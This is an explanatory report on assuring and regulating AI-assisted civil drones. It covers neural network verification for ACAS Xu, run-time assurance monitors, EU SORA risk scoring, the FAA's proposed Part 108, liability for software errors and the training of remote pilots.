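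Each unit of this type is either at zero or above it, so 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. A computer could not check that many one by one, so programs have to rule out large groups of combinations at once.

Researchers have tried many of these programs on networks made from an early version of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for larger drones. Its table of advice was more than two gigabytes, and 45 small networks reproduced it approximately in less than three megabytes. Each network had 300 hidden units. It used the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading and the speeds of both aircraft to score five choices: no alert, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

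In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved several properties of these networks, though some proofs took more than a day. They showed that 42 of the 45 networks would never choose "no alert" when another aircraft was between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching fast. Their program also found a case in which one network broke a rule about continuing a weak left turn.

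Verification soon sped up. Wang, Pei and colleagues reported in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) that their method was on average 200 times faster. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification programs, has since given entrants about two minutes for each ACAS Xu problem.

These proofs cover one piece of advice at a time, but avoiding a collision takes several in sequence. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022), Bak and Tran examined whole encounters and found some that ended in a collision, even assuming perfect sensors, an instant response to advice and another aircraft that flew straight. A network can therefore satisfy a list of sensible rules and still fail to prevent collisions. The networks came from a research prototype, so the finding doesn't show that the operational system is unsafe.

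A proof also depends on an accurate description of the computer. Many verification programs assume exact arithmetic, but a drone's processor rounds its numbers. Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021) that rounding can make a neural network give wrong answers on inputs that had been verified as safe.

For cameras, the larger obstacle is stating what to prove. The ACAS Xu inputs have physical meanings, so "an aircraft close ahead" is easy to define. A colour picture of 640 by 480 pixels has 921,600 input values, and nobody can write down which combinations show a child. A program can sometimes prove that slightly brightening a particular picture won't change the network's answer. That is useful evidence of robustness, but it doesn't show whether the network would recognise a child in a pose or costume unlike any in the test set.

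### Switching to a backup in flight

Run-time assurance is meant to limit the consequences if the learned component is wrong. A simple monitor checks the drone's situation many times a second. If the drone is about to break a limit, the monitor switches control from the learned component to a backup that engineers can certify by conventional methods.

Suppose a learned planner is flying a drone at 15 metres per second toward a radio mast that is on the stored map. The backup can brake at 5 metres per second squared, detecting the problem and switching takes 0.2 seconds, and the drone must stop at least 5 metres away. The monitor calculates the distance it needs:

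distance needed = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking) + margin

This comes to 15 × 0.2 + 15² / 10 + 5 = 30.5 metres. The monitor leaves the planner in control at 40 metres from the mast and switches at 30.5 metres. The drone travels another 3 metres before it starts to brake and 22.5 metres while braking, then hovers 5 metres from the mast. The monitor needs no information about why the planner chose that course.

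The backup should keep control until the drone has a new route that clears the mast by a safe margin. If the monitor returned control to the planner as soon as the drone stopped, the planner might steer toward the mast again, and the drone would lurch back and forth until its battery ran low.

Run-time assurance can greatly reduce the testing needed. If the planner steers the drone into danger once every 1,000 hours and the monitor and backup fail in one such case in 1,000, the drone will crash about once every million hours. Engineers can test each part thousands of times, which is far easier than flying the complete system for 3 million hours. But the calculation assumes the failures are independent. If fog that causes the planner to make errors also makes the backup fail one time in ten, the rate in such cases rises to one crash per 10,000 hours.

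In its roadmap, the FAA asks why the backup isn't always in control if it is safe. In this example, the backup makes the drone hover, so it can't complete a delivery. The FAA also asks whether engineers designed the monitor's model correctly and how confident they can be in the backup. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which assessed run-time assurance among other methods, still recommends new AI-specific standards and better ways of handling uncertainty in the models.

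A position error alone can make the monitor switch to the backup too late. If reflected satellite signals make the drone appear 8 metres further from the mast than it is, the monitor will switch when the true distance is 22.5 metres. The drone needs 25.5 metres to stop, so it will hit the mast at about 5.5 metres per second. A margin of 15 metres would prevent that collision, but it would also trigger the backup on flights where there was good reason to pass within 15 metres of something.

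The monitor also can't protect the drone from an obstacle missing from its data, such as the crane that Amazon's drones hit in Tolleson. A camera network could detect such obstacles, but if the planner relies on the same network, one mistake will affect both the planner and the monitor. Simple rules can also cause harm when their data are wrong, as in Amazon's 2024 crashes in Oregon.

Some errors don't break any limit the monitor can check. If the landing-pad network reports that the pad is clear when a child is standing on it, the drone may descend at the right speed, in the right place and with a full battery. To catch the mistake, the monitor would need a simple rule for recognising a child, and engineers used a network because they had no such rule. They can add a cruder independent check, such as a lidar that stops the descent if anything on the pad rises more than ten centimetres above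 the ground. This check would also stop the drone unnecessarily for an object such as a flowerpot, and it might miss a child lying under a blanket.

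## Approving drone operations and assigning responsibility

A neural network that misses a child when checking a landing pad is more dangerous above a school playground than above a fenced quarry, so regulators judge the whole operation as well as the aircraft. They consider where the drone will fly, whom it could hit and how the operator will respond to a failure. European authorities score each operation, while the FAA has proposed fixed limits for each type of work.

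### Scoring a flight over a suburb

EU rules divide drone flights into three categories. Flights in the low-risk "open" category need no prior authorisation. The most dangerous flights, such as those carrying passengers, are in the "certified" category and need approvals like those for crewed aviation. Most BVLOS flights fall between the two, in the "specific" category, where the operator usually has to send its national authority a risk assessment and wait for permission. The standard method for this assessment is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by JARUS. JARUS published version 2.5 in 2024, and EASA adopted that version in 2025.

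Suppose a firm wants to inspect phone masts across a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre. Its drone is 80 centimetres across, has a top speed of 20 metres per second and flies below 60 metres. The remote pilot sits in an office and can't see the drone.

The firm first works out the ground risk class, which depends on the drone's size and speed and on the number of people below. For a drone up to a metre across and no faster than 25 metres per second, the class is 2 where there are fewer than 5 people per square kilometre, and it rises by one with each tenfold increase in density. The suburb has between 500 and 5,000 people per square kilometre, so the firm starts at class 5.

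It can lower the class by showing that a crash would hurt fewer people. Most residents are indoors most of the time, and a roof will usually stop a light drone, so the class drops by one point. A tested parachute lowers it by another point, making the final class 3.

Each point represents roughly a tenfold change in risk. The suburb has 0.003 people per square metre. If a falling drone sweeps 7 square metres, it will hit 0.003 × 7 = 0.021 people on average, or about one person in every 48 crashes. If the roofs and the parachute each prevent nine injuries in ten, the figure drops to about one person in every 4,800 crashes.

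The firm then finds its air risk class, from a to d, which reflects how likely the drone is to meet a crewed aircraft. Uncontrolled airspace below 500 feet is normally class b over countryside and class c over towns. The firm therefore starts at c but can argue for b with local evidence, such as records showing that helicopters rarely fly that low there. The class also determines how good the drone's detect-and-avoid system must be, with a maximum risk ratio of 0.33 in class c and 0.66 in class b.

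Together, the two classes give the operation's assurance level, known as the SAIL (Specific Assurance and Integrity Level), from I to VI.

| What the authority accepts | Ground class | Air class | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reductions | 5 | c | IV |
| Roofs and parachute | 3 | c | IV |
| Roofs and quieter airspace | 4 | b | III |
| Roofs, parachute and quieter airspace | 3 | b | II |

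The parachute makes no difference to the level until the firm has dealt with the air risk, because every operation in class c is at level IV or above. (It would still make a difference to anyone underneath.)

Each level likewise allows a tenth as many losses of control as the one below it. At level IV, the operator is expected to lose control of the drone no more than about once in 10,000 flight hours, and at level II no more than about once in 100. Without the roofs and parachute, level IV gives 0.021 / 10,000, or about two people hit per million flight hours. With them, level II gives 0.00021 / 100, which is the same. An operator can therefore keep people on the ground about as safe with a very reliable drone as with a less reliable one that does little harm when it crashes.

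The level determines how much proof the firm must give that it meets 17 safety objectives. These cover the competence of the operator and manufacturer, maintenance, the radio link, emergency procedures, crew training, protection against human error, outside services and weather. The authority may require low, medium or high robustness for each. The firm's own declaration is usually enough for low robustness. Medium robustness requires supporting evidence, and high robustness generally requires an independent check. At level II, for example, the firm needs medium robustness for its procedures and low for crew training. At level IV, it needs high robustness for its procedures and medium for crew training, and EASA examines the drone's design.

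The firm also has to show that the drone will stay inside the approved area. This matters most if a crowded place, such as a stadium, is nearby.

SORA gives authorities a common way to compare very different flights, but its inputs are rough. An average of 3,000 people per square kilometre is a poor guide to how many people are on the pavement outside a school at three in the afternoon. The credit SORA gives for people being sheltered by roofs is also worth least then, because many of them are outdoors. SORA has no separate objective for machine learning, so at level II an authority may approve a flight while knowing very little about how the manufacturer trained the obstacle detector.

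### Permits and certificates in the United States

The FAA's approach requires less calculation. Under its proposed Part 108, which the FAA (2025) published with the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), an operator would look up the limits for its type of work. It would need a permit to operate within those limits and usually a certificate to exceed them.

Some conditions would apply to nearly all operators. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, drones would operate from designated sites with controlled access and fly no higher than 400 feet. The FAA would have to approve each area of operation. For approval, the operator would submit the area's boundaries, the approximate number of daily flights, and the takeoff and landing areas. It would also ensure that it had adequate radio coverage and a procedure for losing the link. Flights over concerts, sporting events and crowded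 parks would remain prohibited.

The FAA proposes to sort the ground under drone flights into five categories by population density, with Category 5 the densest. A permit would last two years and cover one of eight types of work. The limits below come from a guide to the proposal by DroneXL (2025) and from *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, a lawyer's summary (Nilsson, 2025).

| Permit | Drones in fleet | Maximum weight (lb) | Densest category allowed |
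|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 100 | 55 | 3 |
| Agriculture | 10 | 1,320 | 1 |
| Aerial surveying | 25 | 110 | 3 |
| Civic interest | 25 | 110 | 3, or any to save life |
| Training | 10 | 1,320 | 1 |
| Demonstrations | 50 | 110 | 2 |
| Flight testing | No limit | 1,320 | 1 |
| Recreation | 1 | 55 | 3 |

The inspection firm would probably need an aerial surveying permit, provided the FAA's population data put the suburb in Category 3 or lower. Power-line work could be simpler, because a drone wouldn't need detect and avoid within 50 feet of power lines, railway tracks, bridges or pipelines, as long as the owner gave permission. The FAA doesn't expect crewed aircraft to fly that close to them.

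Certificates would be available for delivery, agriculture, surveying and civic interest. Operators with certificates would have no limit on fleet size and could use heavier delivery drones, up to 110 pounds. They would need a formal training programme, an assessment of ground and communications risks, and a safety management system, which is an organised process for finding hazards, dealing with them and checking that the fixes work. The FAA would also review the operation more thoroughly beforehand and supervise it more closely afterwards.

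### What the manufacturer declares

Drones under Part 108 would not need the airworthiness certificate that the FAA issues for conventional aircraft. Instead, the manufacturer would test its design against standards agreed on by industry and declare that the design complied, and the FAA would decide whether to accept the declaration. The manufacturer would also have to give the FAA access to its facilities and data, collect safety data from drones in service, and keep those data for two years.

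DroneXL describes several design requirements, including backups for power and propulsion, protection against cyberattack, and 150 hours of test flying without a failure that leads to an unsafe condition. By the rule of three, passing that test would show with 95 percent confidence only that such failures happen less than once every 50 hours on average. A drone that became unsafe once every 100 hours on average would still have about a 22 percent chance of passing. Most of the assurance of safety would therefore have to come from the design standards and from data collected after the drones entered service.

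The manufacturer would also write the operating instructions. These would be unusually influential because they would state which types of work the drone was suitable for, how many drones one person could supervise, and whether the drone needed a supervisor at all.

### The supervisor and the coordinator

Part 108 has no remote pilot. Most operators would instead appoint an operations supervisor, who would be responsible for the safety and security of all their flights, compliance with the rules and staff training. Recreational flyers would be exempt. A flight coordinator, rather than the supervisor, would normally command individual drones, watching the flights and intervening when necessary.

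Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate. They would have to pass TSA security vetting, which could include fingerprinting and a criminal record check. Most would also have to follow limits on working hours, such as 14 hours a day and 50 a week.

The FAA's fact sheet presents the coordinator as a required position for certificated operators, but according to DroneXL, an operator would need one only if the manufacturer's instructions called for it. If the manufacturer left the coordinator out and the FAA accepted that, the drone could fly with nobody monitoring it. An operator could not assign a coordinator more drones than the coordinator could manage safely in normal and emergency conditions, and the FAA would assess each plan to fly several drones individually.

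A coordinator would need at least five hours' operating experience on the same make and model within the previous 12 calendar months, supervised by another coordinator, the operations supervisor or someone else the operator had designated. If those five hours consisted of 25 twelve-minute deliveries, and the drone needed help once in every 1,000 flights, the trainee would have about a 2.5 percent chance of seeing a real problem. Five hours is enough to learn the screen, but the operator would have to stage emergencies for coordinators to practise handling them.

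### Buttons in place of joysticks

The coordinator's controls would have to follow the FAA's principle of "simplified user interaction". The manufacturer could not rely on manual controls such as a stick, throttle or pedals, or on the handheld controllers with joysticks that most drone pilots use today. It could use buttons, knobs and touchscreens, but only for simple commands such as changing speed, height or heading.

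If a helicopter approached, for example, the coordinator might press a button to make the drone descend 100 feet. The software would plan the descent, keep the drone stable and watch for obstacles. The coordinator could not steer the drone between two trees.

Removing the throttle would prevent some accidents, such as the crash of a Malloy T150 in Britain after its pilot switched back to manual flight with the throttle too low. But a coordinator who saw the software choosing a bad path could only send it another simple command and hope that it chose a better one.

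### Why the FAA wants to rely on organisations

In passages that DroneXL quotes from the Part 108 proposal, the FAA describes Part 107, its current rule for small drones, as meant for individuals who fly largely by hand. Part 107 requires a knowledge test because those pilots may not otherwise know the airspace rules, and it focuses less on the reliability of their drones. Under Part 108, the FAA expects software to do most of the flying, and it argues that "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease". Testing the pilot would then reveal little about the safety of the flight, so the FAA would instead examine the drone and the company, which would have to make sure that its staff were competent.

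Commercial UAV News (2025), a trade publication, accepts part of this argument. It says that with thousands of drones in the air, requiring a pilot to approve every avoidance manoeuvre would only cause delay. This is a fair point for delivery fleets, given how long remote pilots take to respond.

The same publication raises the concern that the FAA is moving toward self-regulation, and compares the proposal to the light regulation of banks before the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the FAA could still audit an operator's training and suspend its permit. But it does point to a real weakness in the proposal, since a company that saved money by training its staff badly might go unnoticed until something went wrong.

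In *Clear Words, Safer Skies*, Duquette, a former aircraft dispatcher, suggests a way to reduce that risk. Duquette objects that supervisors and coordinators would only have to be "familiar" with the airspace and its restrictions, with no standard way of proving it. Airline dispatchers don't fly aircraft either, but they share operational control of flights, and the FAA requires them to pass written and practical tests to earn a certificate. A similar certificate for coordinators would fit the FAA's reasoning, because it would test how well they supervise flights and not the hand flying they would never do.

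A personal certificate also gives an employee a reason to refuse an unsafe order. A pilot who takes off in bad weather because the boss insisted can lose the certificate, and with it the ability to work elsewhere. A coordinator who has no certificate risks less by obeying and is in a weaker position to object.

### Objections from people who fly by hand

Many operators who now fly BVLOS under waivers use manual control, and they could not simply keep doing so under Part 108. The law firm DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) reports that some argued the interface rule would remove human intervention as a safety backstop. A coordinator could still stop, turn or recall a drone, so this complaint is overstated, but the rule would remove the close control that a pilot needs to inspect a damaged bridge or look through a window.

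The complaints about cost are harder to answer. A delivery company can spread the cost of a supervisor, security vetting and a safety management system over thousands of flights a day, while a two-person surveying firm can't. Small operators also objected to needing approval for each flying area. The Drone Service Providers Alliance and others said this "effectively becomes another waiver system" and asked for published criteria that operators could apply themselves.

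Another obstacle is that the FAA would accept drones only from the United States or from countries whose airworthiness agreements with it cover unmanned aircraft. DLA Piper reports that no such agreements exist. Manufacturers and public safety agencies warned that this would exclude the vast majority of drones now in use. An operator that met every other condition might still have to replace its fleet.

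Day argues in *What FAA Part 108 Could Mean for Public Safety Drone Operations* that the FAA designed the proposal around planned, automated flights, whereas emergency crews often launch a drone without knowing what they will find. A fire crew may want to follow a person moving between burning buildings, which is hard to do by entering headings and heights. Day also sees no clear way for emergency drones to get priority over delivery traffic, and notes that some police departments have spent years building programmes under Part 107 waivers.

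How much those departments would lose depends on the legal route they use. Government agencies can also fly under Part 91 with a certificate of waiver or authorization, and DroneXL found no intention in the proposal to replace those approvals. An agency that relied on Part 107 waivers might be able to switch to one of these certificates. A volunteer search team with no government connection might have no legal route, because even the civic interest permit would require a contract with a public body.

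### The pilots' alternative

DroneXL's *The FAA Forgot About You in Part 108* describes a proposal by a coalition of six drone groups to keep the FAA's framework for highly automated flights and add a separate one for low-risk flights with a certificated pilot in control. Pilots would need the existing Part 107 certificate, another test of 40 to 60 questions for a BVLOS rating, and ten hours' experience on each type of drone, twice the FAA's figure for coordinators. They could keep using joysticks and their current drones, but each could fly only one drone at a time unless the FAA granted a waiver.

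The coalition would limit this to three kinds of flight:

- Flights slightly beyond sight. Up to half a mile away, the pilot would need no extra help. From there to two miles, the pilot would need an observer or a ground-based system to detect other aircraft.
- Farm work below 50 feet, where the coalition sees almost no chance of meeting a crewed aircraft.
- Flights within 200 feet of a structure, trees or terrain, with a receiver for ADS-B broadcasts.

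The plan has a sensible precedent, since the FAA first allowed flights at night and over people by waiver and later used what it had learned to write general rules. The plan would also let small firms start sooner, because they wouldn't have to wait for manufacturers to build compliant drones.

The case is stronger for flights closer to the pilot. At half a mile, a pilot can still see the sky around the drone and notice a helicopter. At two miles, skill with the joysticks won't help a pilot see a wire that the camera misses or control the drone if the radio link fails. The 200-foot limit is four times the FAA's distance and would bring drones closer to low-flying crop dusters and police helicopters. One member of the coalition, the Pilot Institute, sells training courses and could gain customers from a new rating, although that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

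### Where the rule stands

Part 108 was not in force on 8 December 2026. Ryan (2026) reported that day, in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, that the FAA had missed Congress's 7 December deadline for issuing the final rule. The rule had been with the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews major federal regulations, since 10 July. The FAA had also published the proposal nearly 11 months late.

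The industry association AUVSI asked the administration to publish the rule immediately, along with Part 146, the companion rule for data services. The pilots' association AOPA had instead wanted a revised proposal and another round of comments, mainly because of the changes to right-of-way rules. According to DLA Piper, the FAA may not disclose the changes it is considering during its review, so outsiders can't tell whether the joystick ban or the limits on foreign drones remain. Until a final rule takes effect, operators need waivers or exemptions.

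### Who answers for a software error

Suppose a delivery drone flying under Part 108 hits a new crane and its wreckage injures someone in the street. A data service supplied a list of obstacles, the manufacturer's software was supposed to load it, and the operator approved the route. The accident raises the questions of whom the FAA can penalise and who has to pay the injured person.

When assigning responsibility, the FAA would usually look first at the operator, because the proposal would "shift certain operating responsibilities from individuals to organizations". The operator would have to plan for hazards, maintain the drones according to the manufacturer's instructions and keep its staff trained. Nilsson notes that manufacturers would also remain responsible for the continued safety of their designs, and the FAA would approve and regulate data services under Part 146.

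Part 108 would not settle who owes compensation for an injury. State law mostly decides that in the United States, and meeting a federal safety standard doesn't necessarily protect a company from a claim. An injured person could sue several companies together, and in many states a court can divide the damages among them by their share of the fault.

The manufacturer is the obvious party to sue if its software failed to load the list. Lawyers distinguish between a manufacturing defect, which affects only the items that were made incorrectly, and a design defect, which affects every item. A software error usually resembles a design defect because every copy contains it. The injured person would then typically have to show that the design was unreasonably dangerous, often by pointing to a safer alternative. A lawyer would look for something like Amazon's earlier delivery drone, which had a backup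 sensor that might have contradicted the faulty lidar in Oregon.

The operator would bear more responsibility if it had ignored a safety bulletin, postponed the update or sent out a second drone after losing contact with the first. If the manufacturer had stated in its instructions that no coordinator was needed, the operator would have a good reply to the charge that nobody was watching, and the manufacturer would be in a weaker position because it had made that decision.

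If the obstacle list was wrong, investigators would look next at the data service. An operator could run its own service or hire one, and the service could depend on outside software vendors it didn't control. The map error might have started with one of those vendors. *Part 108*, from the helicopter industry association VAI, calls for the FAA to audit these services, which keep drone traffic separated. Audits might also show who knew about a bad map and when.

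The supervisor is in the most awkward position because they may never have seen the flight and can't inspect the software, yet the FAA, as quoted by DroneXL, describes them as "directly responsible for and the final authority" on the safe operation of every drone in the fleet. Employers normally pay for mistakes their employees make at work, so the supervisor probably wouldn't pay the damages personally, but they could still lose their job or face an enforcement case. That would be fair if they had knowingly sent out faulty drones, but if they had only signed the paperwork, they would be close to the scapegoat that Faas and colleagues warned about in their study of people left with almost no choices.

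Drone accidents are seldom the fault of one party. After a crash like the Orca's in Warwickshire, a court could reasonably find fault with the manufacturer, the operator and the safety pilot. When one company designs, builds and flies its own drones, as Amazon does, an injured person at least doesn't have to work out which company made the mistake. A small inspection firm that buys its drones may have to pay most of the cost of an accident under its contract with the manufacturer.

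Anyone who brings a claim will need evidence. Under Part 108, the operator would keep a record of the flight path and the names of the staff assigned to the flight, the manufacturer would keep its test and configuration records, and the data service would keep a history of its software changes. Investigators would also need the camera images and the output of each learned component, which the FAA's summary doesn't mention.

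EU law makes this kind of claim somewhat easier. A 2024 product liability directive, which EU countries must apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for harm caused by defects even if they were not careless, and their liability can extend to defects introduced by later updates. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult for the injured person to prove a defect, and a defect is likely, the court can presume there was one unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

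## Training and testing civil drone pilots

If a drone injures someone, the operator may have to show that the person in charge of it was competent. Regulators usually judge competence by a written test. Most questions are about regulations, airspace, weather and procedures, and few are about the software that flies the drone.

### Sixty questions in the United States

To fly under Part 107, a person must be at least 16, understand English, be fit to fly and pass a knowledge test. The FAA's *Become a Certificated Remote Pilot* lists no minimum flying time or flight test.

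Candidates have two hours to answer 60 multiple-choice questions and need 42 right answers, or 70 percent, to pass. According to the FAA's *Remote Pilot ‒ Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airman Certification Standards* (2021), 9 to 15 questions are about regulations and another 9 to 15 about airspace. Weather accounts for about 7 to 10, and loading and performance for 4 to 7. The other 21 to 27 cover operations, which include radio calls, airports, emergencies, decision-making, maintenance and the pilot's health.

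"Automated operations" is one of 65 numbered topics under regulations. If the FAA drew its regulations questions evenly from those topics, only 14 to 23 percent of candidates would get a question about automation. Some topics under operations are also relevant, such as losing the control link or satellite positioning. But a candidate can pass with 18 wrong answers, which could easily include every question on these topics.

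The FAA's testing standard for drone pilots marks skills "Not Applicable" throughout, so applicants don't have to pass a flight test. Anyone who fails the knowledge test can retake it after 14 days without further instruction. Pilots of crewed aircraft who have had a flight review in the past 24 months can take an online course instead of the test, so an airline captain could qualify without ever having flown a drone.

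Certificate holders stay current by taking a free online course every 24 months. The regulation, eCFR's *§ 107.65 Aeronautical knowledge recency*, covers only knowledge, so a pilot who hasn't flown for two years can remain current.

The test standard also covers flying several drones at once, but only the rule in Part 107 that prohibits it. Companies such as Wing have waivers of that rule, so what their pilots know about supervising a fleet must come from the company's own training.

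### The EU's open category

According to EASA's *Who issues the remote pilot competency certificate for the 'open' category*, the pilot of a new drone under 250 grams in the EU's low-risk open category only has to read the manual. For a drone of up to 900 grams, or a heavier one that stays at least 150 metres from built-up areas, the pilot takes an online course and then a 40-question online test with a pass mark of 75 percent. The test covers air safety, airspace restrictions, regulations, human limitations, procedures, general knowledge of drones, privacy, insurance and security. Pilots who pass receive the A1/A3 certificate.

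Pilots also need the A2 certificate to fly a drone of up to 4 kilograms closer to people, though normally no nearer than 30 metres. To get it, they practise on their own, declare that they have done so, and take a second test of at least 30 questions on weather, flight performance and ways to reduce the risk to people on the ground.

European pilots have to learn more about automation than American ones. The subjects in EASA's *UAS.OPEN.010 General provisions* include automatic flight modes, how to override them, and how to set the drone's response to a lost link. For the A2 certificate, EASA recommends that pilots practise both manual and automatic control and become proficient with "each automated feature". It also recommends that they practise taking manual control when the automation makes a flight dangerous, recovering from a simulated lost link, and recognising when to report an event.

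That is close to what a supervising pilot needs, but nobody has to watch the practice. Pilots make as many flights as "they deem necessary", and those who misjudge their own flying will probably also misjudge when to stop practising. The exercise in flying without reliable positioning applies only if the drone lets the pilot switch the positioning equipment off.

The A1/A3 certificate requires no practical training. Its holder can fly a 25-kilogram drone, well away from houses, without having to demonstrate that they can control it.

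### Riskier flights in Europe

For some flights in the specific category, EU law fixes the conditions in advance in a standard scenario. To fly under one, a pilot needs a certificate for theory and an accreditation for practical skills, according to EASA's *Are all remote pilots in the 'specific' category required to train*.

In Switzerland, which applies the EU's drone rules, the theory exam for the standard scenarios (STS) has 40 questions in eight subjects, according to the country's aviation authority, FOCA. Pilots with an A2 certificate answer only 30, in five subjects. Droneregler.dk's *Theoretical and practical training for STS* gives the same numbers for Denmark. In Switzerland, a recognised training organisation must also teach and assess pilots' practical skills.

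For any other flight in this category, the operator proposes a course and the national authority decides whether it is adequate.

| Qualification | Written test | Pass mark | Practical part | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Part 107 | 60 questions | 70% | None | Online course every 2 years |
| EU A1/A3 | 40 questions | 75% | None | Every 5 years |
| EU A2 | At least 30 more | 75% | Unsupervised practice, declared by the pilot | Every 5 years |
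| EU standard scenario | 40 questions, or 30 with an A2 | 75% | Training and assessment by a recognised organisation | Every 5 years |
| Other EU specific-category flights | Set in the authorisation | Set in the authorisation | Set in the authorisation | Set in the authorisation |

A pilot can renew a five-year certificate by attending a seminar before it expires. Once it has expired, the pilot has to prove their competence again. The American and European intervals are long compared with the weeks or months in which manual skill fades.

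### Licences in China and Singapore

In China, interim regulations in force since January 2024 require anyone who controls a small, medium or large drone to have a licence from the civil aviation authority. Getting the licence requires training and an official assessment. Pilots of micro and light drones, the two smallest classes, need no licence but must know how to operate them. These classes include most camera drones.

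Manufacturers of farm drones train and test the people who will fly them for ordinary agricultural work, and those who pass receive an operating certificate instead of a licence. A manufacturer is well placed to explain what its software can't do, but it also wants to sell drones, which gives it a reason to keep the course short and the test easy.

Singapore's licence covers flying without satellite positioning, a skill that an American pilot never has to demonstrate.

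### Training people to supervise fleets

A European delivery company usually writes its own training syllabus, including the number of hours, and submits it for approval. Two companies could therefore both comply while training their supervisors for very different lengths of time. For autonomous flights, the operator doesn't have to designate a remote pilot, provided it allocates the pilot's duties properly. Other staff with essential duties complete on-the-job training that the operator designs.

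EASA's *UAS.SPEC.010 General provisions* lists theory topics for operators to teach, including control modes, the difference between automatic and autonomous flight, programmed responses to a lost signal, fatigue and attention. For practical training, on a drone or a simulator, EASA recommends scripted scenarios based on real experience that cover normal flights, abnormal situations and emergencies. Staff should take skill tests and then periodic proficiency checks. The operator should adapt training and assessment to the level of automation.

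EASA recommends that new staff receive in-depth training in situation awareness, decision-making, and stress, fatigue and vigilance. It recommends in-depth training in automation and "the philosophy of the use of automation" only after a change of drone or crew, while initial and recurrent training cover the subject "as required". This suits an experienced pilot who is moving to an unfamiliar autopilot, but a newcomer whose first drone is highly automated needs the training at least as much.

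After a software update, the operator decides how much training its staff need. To do that, it has to know what the update changed, but the Orca crash in Warwickshire showed that even the manufacturer may not know.

EASA suggests an extra module for people who control several drones. It covers the limits of human performance, possible failures, how to override the system, and what to do if several drones have to make an emergency descent. Most of the learning objectives begin with verbs such as "list", "describe" and "explain", so a trainee could meet them without touching a control station. EASA expects practical training alongside the module, but the operator decides whether that includes, for example, rescuing one drone while nineteen others keep flying. In 2019 EASA postponed its guidance on how people should work with autonomous drones until the concept was "mature and globally accepted".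 It has since amended other parts of this material, and EASA (2025) added the term "multiple simultaneous operations".

In the United States, the proposed Part 108 would require flight coordinators to have five hours of supervised experience and would leave much of the remaining training to the company.

American police and fire departments can train their pilots beyond what Part 107 requires. *Oregon Adds Public Drone Training Framework* (Ryan, 2026) describes a template for doing so, which Oregon's aviation department released on 10 July. The template contains written questions, practical flight evaluations, emergency drills, exercises in staying clear of other aircraft, and checklists for deciding whether to launch. Optional sections cover remote operations, authorised BVLOS flights and drones sent to an emergency as first responders. The department's director, Kenji Sugahara, said that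 training and testing "show whether people can actually apply those rules in the field".

Agencies don't have to use the template, and those that do may change it. An agency could limit its emergency drills to manual flying with problems such as a failed motor or a low battery, and never show its pilots what happens when the software makes a bad decision.

ASTM's *Standard Guide for Training for Remote Pilot in Command of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Endorsement* is voluntary. ASTM wrote it for pilots of crewed aircraft who are considering a degree or a job in drone flying, for remote pilots who want to meet a higher standard, and for public agencies that certify their own staff. A university could base a course on the guide, but students wouldn't earn a licence by completing it.

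### Which supervisory skills pilots learn

A person who supervises AI-assisted flight must know the system's limits, read its current mode, judge when to intervene, take over safely and report odd behaviour. These five skills have little to do with steering. The table shows where the FAA's test and EASA's rules and guidance cover each one.

| Skill | US Part 107 test | EU open category, with A2 | EU specific-category guidance |
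|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the system's limits | Written questions may cover lost positioning and lost links | Written test covers limits given in the manual | Theory covers sensor limits, including weaker obstacle avoidance at night |
| Reading the mode | Not listed as a topic | Written test covers automatic modes; pilots practise each feature alone | Theory covers control modes |
| Judging when to intervene | Written questions on decision-making | Pilots practise alone | Scenario training, then an assessment |
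| Taking over | No practice | Pilots practise alone | Emergency scenarios, with periodic checks |
| Reporting odd behaviour | Written questions on accidents and emergencies | Pilots practise recognising and reporting occurrences | Operators record unusual events |

The specific-category guidance covers these skills best, but how well it works depends on the scenarios each operator writes. A trainee who knows that the next exercise is a lost link doesn't have to notice the problem or diagnose it. A better drill would introduce the fault without warning during an otherwise routine hour. It would also include false alarms, so that the trainee could fail by intervening when the software was working properly.

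Reporting is the weakest of the five. If a delivery drone twice pauses beside the same mast and then flies on, a pilot trained to report accidents may not mention it, because nobody was hurt and nothing broke. EU operators must keep records of unusual technical occurrences for at least three years, but the records will be incomplete if supervisors don't recognise strange behaviour or don't think it matters. Manufacturers of learned components need this information because a small change in a network's behaviour may be the only early sign that conditions no longer match those it was trained on.

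### Less training or more practice

The FAA thinks automation lets regulators require less of pilots, and some experimental evidence supports this. In the drone-landing study, pilots' experience made almost no difference when they had help from a learned assistant.

But the assistant was working, and the case for more practice that follows from Bainbridge's argument depends on what happens when software fails. The six drone groups that proposed a separate route for certificated pilots also want more practice than the FAA does. Their pilots would keep using joysticks, so much of that time would presumably go into hand flying. That would help an inspector beside a damaged bridge much more than it would help someone in an office who has to decide whether a drone's position reading is wrong.

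The amount of extra practice a supervisor needs also depends on fleet size. If a drone needs help once in 1,000 flights and makes 20 flights a day, a pilot supervising only that drone would intervene about once every 50 working days. A pilot with 30 such drones would oversee 600 flights a day and intervene about every other day, often enough to stay practiced in the basic procedure.

If trouble comes in 20 equally common kinds, the fleet pilot will meet any particular kind only about once every 33 working days, and the pilot with one drone about once every 1,000, which is more than four years. Staged emergencies therefore matter most for pilots with few drones and for rare failures. They also matter for pilots with several drones, who may have to handle failures on two at once.

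None of this shows that a pilot who does well in training will later supervise drones well. The FAA's test standard is based on regulations, handbooks and safety alerts, and its references include no study comparing test scores with later flying. The laboratory experiments on drone supervision lasted hours and didn't follow trained and untrained pilots into their jobs.

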